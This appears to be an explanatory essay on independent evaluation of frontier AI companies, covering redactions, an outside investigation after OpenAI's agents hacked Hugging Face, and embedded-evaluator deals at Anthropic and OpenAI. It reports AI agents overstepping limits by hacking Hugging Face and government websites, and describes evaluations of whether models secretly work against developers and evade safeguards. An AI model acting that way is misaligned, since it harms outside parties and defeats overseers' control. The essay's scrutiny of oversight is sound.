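### How METR handles redactions

Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before it publishes them. METR reads the full text and judges whether Anthropic's reasons justify each cut and whether the public version shows that something is missing. For a review in October 2025 (METR, 2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted copies of a report on sabotage risk and a draft review by one of its own teams. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

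For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists this evidence and has a section on redactions that states what METR did not review. Readers have to take METR's word for what the five passages contain, which is still better than taking Anthropic's word, because Anthropic's own models are under review. But METR can judge only the cuts it knows about, and if a company left out a whole document, METR might not know to ask for it.

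METR accepted looser terms for a report on four companies in early 2026. Any company could withdraw at any time, for any reason, and each could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but told them it was not asking for their approval.

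The right to withdraw probably gave the companies more power than the right to redact. Readers of a redacted report know that it exists and can ask what is missing, but if a company had withdrawn after an embarrassing discovery, the public might never have learned what METR found.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They then reported that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August. They got a much fuller set of transcripts, which record what the agents did and how they reasoned, only on this third visit.

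The inquiry's findings would have rested on partial data if it had ended on schedule. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to two more visits, which it was free to refuse. The investigators' own record of what was missing also helped them. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

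Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the result "not exactly a complete study". The criticism is fair, although Wijk and colleagues had listed this limitation themselves.

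OpenAI also set the scope and chose the dates. The investigators were there to study how the agents had behaved, not how executives had responded to employees' earlier warnings about monitoring. They did not examine earlier incidents, how OpenAI had run its own investigation, or what it planned to fix.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the terms of the inquiry in general, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it in the text.

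They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they said they knew that a report like theirs might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They still stood by their main claims.

Reporters who hope for another invitation face much the same pressure, but few of them say so in print. The investigators were also acting partly in the public interest, since the public would lose something if companies stopped letting anyone in. Still, readers can't tell which choices the investigators softened. Comparing the public report with the private one would help, but only OpenAI and the investigators have both.

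### "Without editorial control"

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", citing the Hugging Face hack as one of his reasons for wanting to slow AI development. He wrote that Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read that sentence as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

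Amodei's remedy was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside the company and can use its internal systems. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that he promised them desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported that the access would be permanent.

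Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day and promised "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", control their own findings, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. Companies would still be able to protect sensitive information.

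In the week of 12 October, Reuters gave a different account of the private negotiations. Two people familiar with them said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

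Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

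Neither reply contradicts what Reuters reported about 5 October. Anthropic was describing its current conversations, and a company that can remove any passage it considers confidential doesn't need to approve the full text. Reuters did not say which side its sources were on, and an evaluator stood to gain from publicity during a negotiation. The change at Anthropic preceded the story, so the story can't have caused it, though Reuters' questions might have.

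Evaluators had set out their own conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. They asked for independent control over findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. In a proposal published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

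These demands are practical, because an engineer is less likely to admit that a test went badly if her manager is in the room, and an assessment is of little use if it comes out after the company has replaced the model. METR also wanted evaluators who experiment on unreleased models to have roughly the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying the same question, according to a passage Mother Jones quoted.

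### METR's desks at Anthropic

On 15 October, the day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, but METR could publicly question them as long as it did not reveal the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

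Unlike Lewis-Kraus, METR's staff have desks and can look things up for themselves, but Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model) would remain off limits. An earlier version of the Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, said instead that Anthropic could redact these categories, and mentioned only "certain" details of architecture. It is therefore unclear how much of the architecture METR can't see and how much it can see but not publish.

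The difference matters because some of the most important safety questions are about architecture. Suppose METR concluded that a new model's design made its reasoning harder to monitor, and Anthropic removed the description of that design. METR could tell readers that the missing passage was its main evidence and that it disagreed with the cut. Readers would know about the dispute but could not judge who was right. If METR had never been allowed to see the design, it might not have noticed the problem.

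Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can challenge the redactions publicly | None named |
| 3 | Close to that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

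SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. An evaluator that hopes for these has a reason not to displease the company that decides whether to grant them.

Under these terms Anthropic has no veto, so it kept Amodei's promise to METR. It is less clear that it has done so with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, and said in October that its partnerships other than METR's came with more limited access and publication rights. If those limits mean that Faculty needs approval before it publishes, Anthropic will have the editorial control over an embedded evaluator that Amodei said it would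 not have.

In May, METR complained that Anthropic had ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR has since used its position to look into this, and has published an assessment, listed on its website, of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report, evidently the same one, on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development. It says the report raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

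### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, five weeks after it fired three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders. It signed agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, mostly with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
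| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

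OpenAI said the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She asked people to imagine being an employee without Slack who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

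OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. That eases the limits, but assessors have to know whom to ask for, and OpenAI learns whom they want to see.

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four projects valuable but argued that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that no assessor was assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The three dismissed researchers and Mother Jones also saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, and the owner of Mother Jones is suing it, but the published terms support their criticism. METR's access to one training run and Transluce's six weeks of access are much less than an employee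 has.

OpenAI came closer to keeping its promise of editorial independence. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a redaction affects what it was able to conclude.

Apollo's interviews are subject to stricter terms than a reporter's. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would need to find the logs or ask OpenAI to formally confirm her account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment, but it could not repeat what the engineer said. A newspaper could print her account without naming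 her, though it would be less likely to see the logs.

In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI over what the state's Attorney General described as 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face hack. The state can ask for documents in that case without OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI did not choose who would bring it.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

On 29 September, two weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that Trump has called "morally binding". The companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether their safety controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

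On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by the same date. OpenAI had already said that its agreements with the four assessors supported its commitments under the accord.

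The companies will pick the auditors themselves. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's centre for testing AI models, said the companies were promising to write their own rules and choose who would grade them. He said they were not asking for more oversight from the centre, though it could do the work. Stosz now works for Transluce, which would benefit from clearer rules and which OpenAI has since picked as one of its auditors.

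So far, both companies have picked some evaluators whose earlier findings were unfavorable to them. OpenAI signed up Transluce two months after Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months after METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate. However, both companies were under heavy public pressure in the autumn of 2026 and could choose differently when that pressure eases. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or not, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

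The evaluators also differ in how much they depend on the companies' money. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of the most advanced ones. It uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies, though, and Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had used about $400,000 of it at OpenAI. METR could have paid for that computing with less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it had raised in the six months to August, but it would find the access harder to replace.

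Goodfire is in a different position. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned OpenAI down, according to Zvi. To Zvi, Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than a report by someone with no obligations to OpenAI.

METR's model will be hard to extend to all six companies by the end of December. Only a few small groups, mostly non-profits, do this work, and somebody has to pay for more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power, possible conflicts of interest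 and a lack of uniform rules.

Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets out what those auditors must check and requires the company to publish their opinion. The dates the White House announced concern hiring, internal controls and a meeting of directors. On 1 January a reporter will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. She should also ask whether the auditor can publish a finding the company dislikes, and whether she can see the contract clause that says so.
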